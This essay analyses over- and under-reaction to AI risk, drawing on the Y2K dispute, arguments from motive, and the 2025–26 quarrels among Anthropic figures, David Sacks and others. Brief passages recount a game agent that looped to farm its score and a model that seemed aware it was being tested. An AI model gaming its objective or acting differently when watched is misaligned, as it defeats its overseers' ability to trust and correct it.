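# Over-reaction and Under-reaction in Judging AI Risk

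## What does it mean to over-react or under-react to a risk?

A response to a danger is an over-reaction if its burdens outweighed its likely benefits, judging by the evidence available when someone chose it. It is an under-reaction if that evidence justified a stronger response. Doctors, engineers and insurers have long dealt with both errors, mostly for well-documented dangers such as heart attacks and house fires. The argument over artificial intelligence (AI) is largely about dangers whose worst forms have never happened, and each side accuses the other of one of the two errors.

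People fear different things from AI. Some fear misuse, such as a person with bad intentions using a capable system to write malware, run frauds or help with a biological weapon. Others worry about accidents, in which a system makes a serious mistake though nobody means harm. Route Fifty's *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions* (2026) gives a case from policing, the mistaken identification of Angela Lipps. The gravest fear is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend and people can no longer correct or stop them. This fear is strongest for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Some researchers count loss of control as an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

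The hoped-for benefits of AI include faster medical and scientific research, expert help for people who cannot afford it now, less drudgery, and higher incomes. These should be weighed against the risks because a precaution that delays AI also delays whatever good it would have done.

### The two errors

In the simplest picture only two things vary: whether the danger is real, and whether anyone takes the precaution.

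| | The danger is real | The danger does not exist, or is much smaller than claimed |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone takes the precaution** | The precaution prevents or limits the harm. Cost: its price, plus any harm that gets through. | A false alarm leads to a needless precaution. Cost: its price, the benefits it held back, and some trust in the next warning. |
| **Nobody takes it** | The harm arrives in full. Cost: the harm itself. If there was evidence of the danger beforehand, this is a missed warning. | Nothing happens. Cost: nothing now, though people may conclude that ignoring warnings is safe. |

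Statisticians call an alarm without a danger a false positive, and a danger without an alarm a false negative.

The table leaves out how large the danger is and how strong the precautions are. A person can over-react to a real danger by spending ten times what was needed to deal with it. The table also records outcomes, which nobody knows when deciding how to react. So the outcome alone does not prove that someone over-reacted to a false alarm or under-reacted before a disaster.

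### Credence, attention and action

Someone who complains that people are over-reacting to AI may mean that they believe in the danger too readily, talk about it too much, or want to do too much about it. People can make one of these mistakes without making the others. The first concerns credence, which is how probable a person thinks a claim is. The second concerns attention, which is the time, research money and public discussion that a question gets. The third concerns action, which is the precautions people take.

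A homeowner who thinks she smells gas might put the chance of a leak at one in twenty and check the stove at once. She may be right both to think a leak is unlikely and to check anyway. If she had the whole street evacuated because of the same faint smell, she would be over-reacting, even though she still put the chance of a leak at one in twenty.

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) relies on this separation in *Big Bang, Low Bar*. He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He applies this rule to a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, which told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI was already doing harm. Price objects that the editors dismissed the question without the expertise, or the near-certainty, that doing so would require. He says he is not taking a side on whether the catastrophe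 will happen. His argument is about whether the possibility deserves attention, and it requires only a small credence in that possibility.

The editors could reply that attention is scarce, and that time spent on distant harms is taken from present ones. Price grants that time and money are finite, but answers that the rules for AI will have to deal with both kinds of harm anyway. That seems right, but his rule sets a lower bar for larger disasters, so anyone can clear it by describing a large enough one. The rule therefore needs some way to exclude invented disasters. Price relies on expertise for this, pointing out that the people who are worried include leading scientists in the field, such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley.

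### Evidence and outcome

A family that insures its house for forty years and never has a fire did not waste the premiums. A drunk driver who gets home safely still drove recklessly, and the police would have charged him if they had stopped him on the way. In both cases people judge the choice by what the chooser could have known at the time, not by how it turned out.

Institutions find this harder. The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded after its launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. As Price recounts, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the O-rings (elastic seals in the booster rockets), had argued for hours the day before that the weather was too cold to fly. Under pressure from NASA, Thiokol's managers overruled them. If the seals had held, the decision would have been just as bad, but hardly anyone would have heard of it. NASA's management said its goal was no more than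 one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed estimated the rate at nearer one in 100. At that rate, 99 out of 100 flights return safely, and each return looks like proof that the people who worried were exaggerating.

The political scientist Moshe Maor (2019), in *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment*, calls a policy an over-reaction if it imposes social costs, objective or perceived, without producing benefits that offset them. Read strictly, this definition depends on results rather than evidence, so much unused insurance would count as an over-reaction unless peace of mind is a benefit. The definition is more useful to a historian assessing a past policy than to someone who must choose before the results are known, as everyone now arguing about AI must.

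Judging a reaction by the evidence a person had leaves a loophole, because people can avoid evidence by not looking for it. An official who ignores a danger nobody knows anything about may have acted reasonably on the available evidence and still have under-reacted by not running a cheap test that would have provided more. Outcomes matter too, though a single one is weak evidence of whether a judgement was sound. A forecaster whose predicted disasters repeatedly fail to happen loses credibility, which is why the historical record of warnings matters.

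### The year 2000 bug

The best-known dispute over a disaster that did not happen is about 1 January 2000. Programmers had saved storage space by writing years with two digits, so a computer might read "00" as 1900. People feared that payrolls, banks, power stations and lifts would all fail at once. The US Commerce Department estimated that American government and business spent about $100 billion on repairs, and worldwide estimates ranged from $200 billion to more than $500 billion.

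*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), from the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, lists hundreds of faults, including late Medicare payments, double billing on credit cards and a degraded spy satellite system, none of which caused serious disruption.

Either the repairs worked or there was not much to repair, and that result fits both explanations equally well. In *The last word on Y2K* (2000), the economist W. Brian Arthur told a parable about a medieval town that hires rat preventers at great expense. No rats come, and the city fathers summon the preventers to complain about the bill. John Koskinen, who coordinated the White House's work on the bug, said in an interview for the Office of International Information Programs' *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000) that it was ironic that people doubted the problem because the repairs had gone well. He was right that success and a false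 alarm look alike from the outside, but for the same reason, defenders of a precaution that achieved nothing can always say that it worked.

To judge whether the preparation was excessive, we can look at people who prepared less. The economist John Quiggin (2005) relies heavily on this comparison in *The Y2K scare*. Italy's official body for the Y2K bug first met in February 1999, and Italians repaired only critical systems. A British group, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany around the new year. Both countries came through unharmed, and so did the small firms and schools that had done nothing. According to National Geographic, Italy, Russia and South Korea had no more trouble than the countries that spent heavily.

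Defenders of the spending have several answers, of uneven strength:

- **Less to go wrong.** Koskinen said that many countries still ran their power and telephone systems on analog equipment, which did not care about the date. Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries and calls it absurd for Italy. He adds that old mainframe software, where the bug was most at home, should have made less advanced countries worse off.
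- **Borrowed repairs.** The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* points out that software patches went out worldwide, so that they covered people who had not prepared. Late starters also had other people's findings. Koskinen's favourite example was lifts, which experts had thought at risk until about a year of testing showed that they were fine. Quiggin asks why Australia, in that case, did not wait and borrow too. But somebody has to test the lifts first.
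- **Hidden failures.** The Senate Special Committee found that 32 countries had reported no incidents to the international coordinating centre, though reliable news services had reported some there. This can hide a good many small faults. It could not hide a national power cut.

The comparison does show that rich countries that repaired only their critical systems avoided catastrophe, and that most small organisations could safely have followed what Quiggin calls "fix on failure", mending each fault when it appeared. It does not show what would have happened in a country that repaired nothing, because there was no such country. Koskinen thought that without repairs the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened, and he cited an estimate by Los Angeles County that about 60 per cent of its systems would have stopped. Both claims come from people who ran the repairs, and nobody could test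 them. Some bugs were missed and did harm. A commentary in Gulf Times describes a medical screening system that went wrong in January 2000 and led staff to tell high-risk women that they needed no further tests. Quiggin wanted vigorous work on critical systems, so the dispute is over how far the effort should have extended beyond them.

Whether that spread was an over-reaction depends on which date's evidence is used to judge it. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 per cent of embedded chips (the processors inside machines) to fail. Koskinen estimated that there were 30 to 50 billion such chips, so the forecast implied at least 600 million failures. Testing in the last quarter of 1999 cut the expected rate to 0.001 per cent, or at most 500,000 failures. The Senate committee defends the spending by citing what it had heard in 1998 and early 1999. On that evidence, it was sensible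 to check a power station's controls, even if the check found nothing.

Quiggin thinks the evidence suggested by early 1999 that serious Y2K failures were unlikely, and that it was decisive by the middle of the year. By then many organisations, some of them badly prepared, had begun their 2000 financial year without a serious breakdown. The consultancy Gartner had predicted that 35 per cent of all failures would come during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000, so the absence of serious failures in 1999 suggested there would be none in 2000 either. This inference is strong for the unprepared organisations but weaker for large ones, which avoided failures in 1999 partly because they had already made repairs. For the unprepared organisations, a response that was reasonable in 1998 had become an over-reaction a year later, but the spending continued.

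Quiggin's explanation is that managers were blamed only for under-reacting. A manager who argued for waiting would gain little if he was right and face lawsuits if anything broke, while one who overspent risked almost nothing. Koskinen, on the opposite side of the argument, described the same incentive: no executive with a broken system could have said, "Look how much money I saved by not fixing it right." Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion and accounted for it in a 17-page report with no analysis of costs and benefits. In *Y2K*, written twenty-five years after the event, Quiggin finds that hardly anyone has changed their mind.

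### The emergency room and the court

Some institutions lean towards one kind of error on purpose. The philosopher Heather Douglas gives two examples in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, in a passage that Price quotes. Emergency rooms accept a very high rate of false alarms to avoid sending home someone who is having a heart attack, and criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting an innocent one. They do this because of the error costs, meaning what is lost through each kind of mistake compared with choosing correctly. A needless cardiac work-up takes some hours and a bed, while a missed heart attack can kill. A wrongful conviction takes years from an innocent person's life.

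The two institutions can lean in opposite directions without distorting their view of the facts. A doctor may think a heart attack unlikely and still keep the patient overnight, while a juror may think the defendant probably did it and still acquit.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on what happens after it. Tests for infectious disease often allow extra false positives to avoid missing contagious people. Route Fifty notes that medical staff then look into the cases, which limits the harm of a false alarm. When a police system raises an alert, an officer may confront the wrong person, causing harm before anyone has checked the alert.

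Price compares judging AI risk to judging symptoms in an emergency room. He argues that wrongly dismissing a catastrophe would do so much harm that the burden of proof falls on those who want to set the worry aside. This is a strong argument for giving the risk attention, since a false alarm would take up only some researchers' time and some newspaper space. Strong action needs more argument, because the action threshold, the probability of harm above which a precaution is justified, rises with the burden the precaution imposes. A permanent worldwide ban would therefore have a higher threshold than the six-month pause in training the most powerful systems that many scientists called for in an open letter of March 2023.

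## Does it count against a warning that it comes from fear or self-interest?

John Koskinen ran the White House's work on the Y2K bug, so he had an obvious reason to say afterwards that the work had been necessary. But we can't tell from his motive whether the New York Stock Exchange could have opened without the repairs. People often overlook this in disputes about AI and reject a claim by explaining why someone would want to believe it or say it, which is an argument from motive.

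### Bulverism and the genetic fallacy

In an essay from the 1940s, the writer and scholar C. S. Lewis complained that people assume an opponent is wrong and then explain how he became so silly (passages reprinted in Futility Closet, 2023). He called this habit Bulverism, after an imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver hears his father say that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply that he only says so because he is a man. Lewis wanted people to show the error first, and then look for its psychological causes if they still cared.

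Lewis's own example is a man who has done his accounts and believes he has a large balance at the bank. The only way to find out whether this is wishful thinking is to "sit down and work through the sum yourself", not to study the man's state of mind. If the sum is right, his wishes make no difference. They may explain a mistake, but only after someone has found it by checking the arithmetic.

Philosophers call the wider error the genetic fallacy, which is judging whether a claim is true by where it came from. Lewis accepted that beliefs have causes. David Llewellyn Dodds, commenting on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), quotes Lewis's view that a reason is a special kind of cause, and that the Bulverist credits himself with reasons and his opponent only with causes that are not reasons. Either side of the AI debate can do this to the other. An investor in AI companies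 would like AI to be safe, and the director of a charity that warns about AI would like her work to matter. If a motive were enough to refute a claim, it would refute both the claim that AI is safe and the claim that it is dangerous.

Fear is harder to interpret as a motive than money, because evidence can cause it. A walker who is afraid of a dog may be timid, or he may have seen it bite someone. Until we know which, we learn very little from calling his warning fearful. Psychologists have studied how fears and wishes distort judgement, but even if we proved that a warning came from bias, we would still have to check whether it was correct.

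### When a motive matters

An outsider often cannot check the calculation behind a warning. The motive of the person giving it matters when the listener has to take the warning on trust, but not when she can check the argument or evidence herself. If a roofer takes a homeowner up the ladder and shows her the hole, it does not matter that he wants the job. It matters a good deal if he goes up alone and she has only his word that the roof is damaged.

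We can calculate how much it matters. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an old house's roof is failing. She hires an independent surveyor, who earns the same fee whatever he finds. He gives warnings for 80 per cent of failing roofs and, through caution or error, for 20 per cent of sound ones. Among 1,000 such houses, 100 have failing roofs. The surveyor gives warnings for 80 of those and for 180 of the 900 sound ones, so 80 of his 260 warnings are correct. After a warning, the buyer should therefore put the chance at about 31 per cent.

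Now suppose a roofer who hopes to replace the roof warns about 90 per cent of failing roofs and 80 per cent of sound ones. Over the same 1,000 houses he gives 810 warnings, of which 90 are correct, so his warning should raise the buyer's credence only to about 11 per cent.

The seller of the house has the opposite interest. Suppose he warns the buyer about 20 per cent of failing roofs and, by honest mistake, about 2 per cent of sound ones. The table gives the results for all three people, assuming that each either warns the buyer or tells her the roof is fine.

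| Who speaks | Warns if the roof is failing | Warns if the roof is sound | Buyer's credence after a warning | Buyer's credence after an all-clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyor with no stake | 80% | 20% | 31% | 3% |
| Roofer who wants the job | 90% | 80% | 11% | 5% |
| Seller of the house | 20% | 2% | 53% | 8% |

If the buyer took the roofer for a surveyor and then learns who he is, her credence that the roof is failing should fall from 31 per cent to 11, close to the 10 per cent she started with. It should fall below 10 only if he warns about sound roofs more often than failing ones. His wish for work is not evidence that the roof is sound, so a buyer who thinks "he just wants the job, so the roof must be fine" is mistaken. Even a one in ten chance that the roof is failing may be reason enough to pay for a surveyor.

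Self-interested reassurance should be discounted in the same way as self-interested warnings. When the seller says the roof is fine, the buyer should lower her estimate of the chance that it is failing only from 10 to 8 per cent, since he would probably have said so anyway. If he admits that it is failing, she should raise her estimate to 53 per cent. But a statement against interest is not always strong evidence. The roofer speaks against his interest when he calls a roof sound, but his all-clear counts for less than the surveyor's because he so rarely gives one, even when the roof is sound. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often a person says a thing when it is true than when it is false.

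These percentages are invented, and in a real dispute nobody knows the true ones. Someone who accuses an AI company of crying wolf is in effect estimating that the company would have issued the same warning if there had been no danger. A motive is only a small part of the evidence needed to support that estimate.

### The charge of fear-mongering

The best-known quarrel of this kind began in October 2025 with a speech by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. In the speech, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair, but with AI, he said, we find "a real and mysterious creature".

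Clark's comparison assumes what he had to prove, but he also offered evidence. He recalled an AI agent that he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had described in 2016. It was meant to win a boat race in a video game, but it circled endlessly, crashing and catching fire, to keep hitting the same high-score barrel. He also cited published test results for Anthropic's latest model, which showed more signs that it sometimes acted as though it knew it was a tool. And he said that AI systems were starting to write parts of the code for their successors. Readers can examine these claims, and dispute what follows from them, without considering how much Clark earns.

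Clark also argued from motive. He said that many people "desperately want to believe" the creature is only a pile of clothes, and that some were spending huge sums to persuade everyone else. This reply to sceptics is no better than the charge made against him a day later.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Regulatory capture usually means that an industry gains control of the officials who should police it. Sacks means, as Fortune (2026) explains it, that Anthropic uses fear to win rules so strict that only Anthropic can easily comply with them, which would shut out startups and open-source models.

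Sacks did not say what was wrong with Clark's account of the technology, so as a reply to it his post was plain Bulverism. But he also claimed that Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups, and people can investigate that. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, the dispute seems to have been about California's SB 53, a law that requires AI developers to be more open about their work and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it in public. After the law passed, OpenAI said it could "live with it". If the law protected large developers from small ones, the other large developers would have had a reason to support it too.

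Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could help the whole industry. He compared such rules to the labels on food and medicine. Thresholds address much of the complaint about startups, but they are less reassuring to a small firm that hopes to grow past them.

The argument then moved further from the technology. A week later, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) stressed his agreement with Vice President JD Vance about using AI to help people. He also listed Anthropic's partnerships with government agencies, according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). He was defending himself against a charge of disloyalty and replying to a man who had his own stake in the dispute. Amodei had opposed the administration's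 attempt to stop states from regulating AI, as Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* recounts. If readers discount Clark because his company might gain from regulation, they should also discount an investor and official who wanted less of it.

### August 2026: is the warning bad for business?

The investor Gavin Baker made a different complaint in August 2026. He said that Amodei's warnings had helped turn Americans against AI, and data centres in particular, and that Amodei should try to be "a more positive advocate for his own industry". Amodei replied that he had talked about risks and benefits about equally (Indian Express, 2026). He blamed the hostility on a lack of trust in companies and governments, and said the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

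Baker's point has no bearing on whether the warnings are true, since a true warning can be bad for business. It also fits badly with the charge that Anthropic issues warnings for profit, because Anthropic needs data centres too. Both men could be right if the warnings hurt Anthropic's rivals more than they hurt Anthropic, but someone would have to show that they do.

Amodei also objected that Silicon Valley treats regulation and regulatory capture as the same thing, while many people elsewhere see regulation as a way to restrain companies. Sacks answered that rules often exist because wealthy industries persuaded governments to write them. Both kinds of rules are common, so someone has to read a proposed AI law to find out which kind it is.

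### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. In posts on X that received well over 100 million views, he wrote that the people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends. He added, "This is not a marketing stunt," because he expected some readers to dismiss the warning by questioning the motive behind it.

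His circumstances support him on that point. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he told Axios he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees' shares vest after six, so he had no shares to raise the price of. He left two months before he would have received shares in one of the world's most valuable startups, so he probably means what he says.

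Coxon's sacrifice is evidence of his sincerity, but his testimony covers less than the headlines suggested. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, and he told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction. He mainly reported what his colleagues believed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), supported him on this. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that Hubinger replied in public that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The rest of Coxon's case is a forecast about systems that do not exist yet. He may be better placed than most people to make it, but his courage in resigning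 does not make it more accurate.

Much of the reaction was about how the posts had spread. On the *All-In* podcast, Sacks found it suspicious that the *Wall Street Journal* had a story out within hours. According to L'ADN's *Le tweet de Jacob Coxon, une vaste opération de manipulation ?*, he said someone he knew had seen the article online 18 minutes before Coxon posted, a claim nobody can now verify. The technology publication Pirate Wires then reported that a communications firm with clients in AI safety had worked with Coxon on media appearances and had tried to book him an interview for the day after he resigned. When the Fox News host Bret Baier asked whether he had worked with third parties on his campaign, Coxon had answered, "Not at all." Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* notes that the Pirate Wires investigation did not challenge what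 he said about the risk.

If Coxon misled Baier, people should trust him less on anything for which he is the only source, such as what executives told him in private. That would not affect Hubinger's statement or any argument that readers can follow for themselves. Having a publicist doesn't explain 170 million views either, since many causes have publicists. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) gives the simpler explanation that fear attracts attention and a year of startling news about AI had made the public ready to listen.

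### "Go ahead"

Within days Amodei had called on AI companies to slow the development of their most advanced systems, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had agreed. Sacks's reply of 13 September, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), is a better argument than his post from the previous year. He told them to go ahead, writing that their two companies led the field and so could slow down without anyone's permission if their unreleased models were frightening enough.

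Sacks admitted in the same post, "I don't see what you see in the lab." The public doesn't see it either, so for now part of the warning rests on the word of the people giving it, and it is fair to question their motives and those of the people who check it. Sacks claimed that METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, is too close to Anthropic's investors and staff to count as independent. Such ties would be a reason to want METR's methods and data made public, so that others could check the results without having to trust METR.

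He then proposed a test, saying that if the companies did not slow down on their own, everyone would know they had only wanted regulatory capture. A refusal would be some evidence of insincerity, but it has another possible explanation. According to Coxon, people at Anthropic understand the danger and race anyway because they believe nobody else would act responsibly in their place. They may be fooling themselves, but Sacks used similar reasoning about China. According to Asianet Newsable, he told CBS News that "if we just pause all development, they will race ahead". Someone who thinks stopping alone would only give the lead to a worse competitor can sincerely want everyone to stop and still refuse to go first.

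One of the motives Sacks alleged also counts against his conclusion. He wrote that the companies have selfish reasons to slow down because they face enormous legal liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. They have those reasons only if their products could enable such an attack, which would be a serious danger, though not one of extinction. On CBS he called the mood a "panic" and said that politicians gain from stirring up fear in an election season. They may well gain from it, but like the roofer's wish for work, that is little evidence about whether the danger is real.

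People can doubt the catastrophe without questioning the motives of those who warn of it. *Breakthrough Journal*, whose writers have spent years disputing environmentalists' predictions of disaster, is sceptical of AI doom as well. But its article *p(Doom) Is Stupid* complains that "psychodramas and corporate conspiracies" have crowded out careful study of the risk, and then examines how a disaster would have to happen. Lewis recommended this approach of testing a claim before asking why people make it.

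### Scott Alexander's reply

In October 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that several stories about why AI companies talk about extinction are "clearly false". Some say the companies want to make their products sound powerful, and others say they want to distract people from present harms such as plagiarism. The most popular story is that they want rules that leave the field to a few big firms. Alexander argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

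He cites a survey of outside experts by Grace and colleagues, which covered 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. By his account, more than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, and several people who left AI companies to warn about them. This evidence shows that company marketing is not the only source of the alarm. It does not show that outsiders are "just as" worried as insiders, because he gives no comparable figure for people inside the companies.

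People outside a company can also have a stake. Some of those who left now run organisations devoted to AI risk, and in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* (2023), Nirit Weiss-Blatt accused campaigners of "Panic-as-a-Business". That charge does not fit the academics in the survey, few of whom make a living from raising alarm, but they may not have reached their views independently. If two surveyors inspect the roof independently and both warn the buyer, her credence should rise to 64 per cent, but if one has only read the other's report, it should stay at 31 per cent.

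Alexander's best evidence is the dates. Amodei was debating the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology. Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, before he had any business in it. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. All three were discussing the danger before they had an AI product, so they cannot have invented the fear to sell one.

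That rules out one motive, but it doesn't make them reliable. Someone who made up his mind in 2013 might give the same warning today whatever his laboratory had found, and then his warning would be no more informative than the roofer's. The companies can fix this by publishing what they have found since.

By Alexander's test, early statements count in Amodei's favour, so they should also count in favour of Yann LeCun, whom Alexander treats less kindly. Alexander mentions in passing that LeCun, who shared the award with Hinton and Bengio, is not worried and runs a $3 billion AI company. But Weiss-Blatt quotes LeCun comparing AI doomism to an apocalyptic religion in 2023. LeCun worked for Meta at the time, which had its own stake in AI, but he did not yet have the $3 billion company.

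The claim that the plot would be a stupid one is harder to accept, because the warnings have benefits as well as costs. Baker blamed them for opposition to data centres, and Anthropic's staff raised the September alarm that its product might kill everyone while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which was a strange time to do it. But Newcomer's *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark*, which takes Anthropic's fears to be sincere, argues that they have also been good for business, because they attract customers who want powerful models and researchers who want to work somewhere careful. An agreed slowdown might also save billions of dollars in training costs, and a company could profit from any of these effects without having plotted them.

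### Sincere people with something to gain

Alexander's case is therefore strong evidence against a conspiracy, but it does little to rule out a conflict of interest. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many views about AI safety are "very genuinely held" but that commercial considerations are also a major factor (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*). Cheaper models that anyone can download are catching up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that the gap had shrunk to just over four months. A rule restricting such models would protect the two companies' income, whether or not it made the public safer.

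Alexander quotes Altman's hope in 2015 that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". Altman had no AI company to protect at the time, so he probably meant it. But a company that believed it was one of the good guys would want the same thing.

This is a reason to judge the warning and the remedy separately. A homeowner who has seen the hole in her roof can believe the roofer and still get a second quote. Someone judging a proposed AI law can similarly ask which firms would bear its costs, whether small developers are exempt, and whether people with no shares in the leading companies would choose the same rule. SB 53 does fairly well on these questions because it mostly requires developers to disclose information. An exemption from antitrust law, which Sacks accused Amodei and Altman of wanting, needs much closer scrutiny. Companies allowed to agree to slow down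 together may also find it easier to agree on prices, even if the danger is as great as they fear.

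## Is the dismissal of AI warnings itself motivated?

People who worry about AI often accuse their critics of motivated reasoning in return. Jack Clark, for example, compared AI to a creature in a bedroom and said that many people badly want it to be a pile of clothes. An AI catastrophe would be terrible and preparing for one would be expensive, so nearly everyone has some reason to hope that the warnings are wrong.

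### How motivated reasoning works

Motivated reasoning means reaching or defending a conclusion because one wants it, usually without noticing. For example, a homeowner who can't afford a new roof reads a surveyor's bad report closely, finds that he got the age of the house wrong, and pays for a second opinion. When the second surveyor tells her the roof is fine, she doesn't check what age he put down. She could honestly defend each step, but she goes wrong by checking bad news harder than good news and by stopping once she hears what she had hoped for.

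Psychologists can produce something like this in a laboratory. *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002) describes an experiment in which 20 pairs of Stanford students took a supposed test of social intelligence, matching 18 photographs to people's descriptions of themselves. The scores were fake. The experimenters told one student in each pair, chosen at random, that he or she had scored at the 80th percentile, and told the other the 30th. Both then rated the test's validity from 1 to 7. The students with high scores gave it an average of 4.53 and those with low scores gave it 2.13. The results fitted a self-serving bias in 15 of the 20 pairs.

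Who "failed" was random, so the low scorers did not start out knowing more about bad tests than the others. But wishful thinking may not fully explain their ratings. A student with good reason to think herself perceptive also has some reason to doubt a test that ranks her near the bottom. An AI researcher who has built harmless systems for twenty years may similarly doubt a frightening test result because of his experience or because of his hopes, and an onlooker can't easily tell which.

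### The bias blind spot

The psychologists then described the self-serving tendency to the students and asked how much each person's score had influenced that person's rating. On the same scale, students put the influence at 4.30 for their partners and 3.57 for themselves. Most of the difference came from the high scorers, who thought their partners had been making excuses.

People see bias in others more readily than in themselves, a tendency called the bias blind spot. Pronin and colleagues asked 24 Stanford students to rate how strongly they and the average American showed eight common biases, on a scale from 1 to 9. The students gave themselves 5.31 and the average American 6.75. Stanford students might think they are cleverer than the average American, so the psychologists asked another class of 30 to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap was smaller, at 5.05 against 5.85.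 A survey of 76 travellers at San Francisco airport gave a similar result.

Vanity can't be the whole explanation, because people did not claim to be better than others at avoiding procrastination or stage fright. They notice those failings in themselves, whereas a biased judgement feels like an ordinary one. Telling people about a bias doesn't help much. In a further study, 79 of 91 students rated themselves better than the average Stanford student. After reading a description of this tendency, only 24 per cent of the 79 accepted that it had affected them. Most of the rest said their ratings were accurate, and 13 per cent thought they had been too modest.

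Pronin (2007), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, names two main sources of the bias blind spot besides self-flattery. People look for bias by introspection, which seldom reveals any, and they are convinced that they see the world as it is, so they conclude that anyone who sees it differently is biased. The second source is very harmful in arguments about AI, because anyone who finds the danger either obviously real or obviously absent will want an explanation for every intelligent person who disagrees.

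Later research has also found the blind spot, but part of it may come from how psychologists ask about it. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, found it in two experiments with 1,057 people. They point out that participants in such studies first read that people in general show a bias, and then rate the average person. The instructions more or less give them the answer for other people but not for themselves. In the first experiment, 74 per cent of participants rated others above the midpoint of the scale and about half rated themselves above it, which fits this explanation. This objection applies more strongly to the questionnaires than to the experiment with pairs, where each student judged one particular partner.

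Intelligence offers little protection against bias. Mandel and colleagues recount a 2012 study by West and colleagues in which people who scored higher on measures of cognitive ability had larger blind spots about their own biases, though they were generally no less biased when tested. Later researchers have not consistently found that higher ability goes with a larger blind spot. Still, none of this suggests that brilliant computer scientists on either side of the AI risk debate are exempt.

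### Motives for alarm

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, listed motives for alarm in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in The Batch. Several are familiar commercial motives, such as burdening competitors with rules and making a product sound powerful. He adds that firms that help others comply with regulations benefit from more regulation, and that warnings let companies and legislators present themselves as saviours.

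Ng also describes how an honest person might drift into exaggeration. The person makes a mild statement about the dangers of AI, gets some praise, makes a stronger one, and eventually feels bound to stay consistent. This is more believable than a plot because it doesn't require anyone to lie. But it can happen to anyone who takes a public position, including Ng, who mentions that he also wrote about exaggerated fears of AI the previous Halloween. To his credit, Ng declares his sympathy for open-source software, admits that motives are hard to guess, and says he prefers to argue about the merits of a policy.

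The economist Robin Hanson argues in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023) that people are "othering" AIs, treating them with the suspicion that groups have long shown to outsiders. He attributes this partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to fear of change, made worse by ignorance of what future AIs will be like. He is probably right that ignorance leaves room for fears, though it leaves just as much for hopes.

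*Othering* is also a loaded word, since people are right to be suspicious of some outsiders, such as an invading army. The essay *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* shows that Hanson's argument depends on a claim about AI. People fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill, to seize power or to create a worthless future. Hanson holds that these beliefs are false, and concludes that the extra fear must be a bias towards one's own kind. If the beliefs are true, the extra fear is not a bias. Hanson therefore has to show that AIs will be safe before he can attribute the fear to bias, and he spends most of his article trying to do so.

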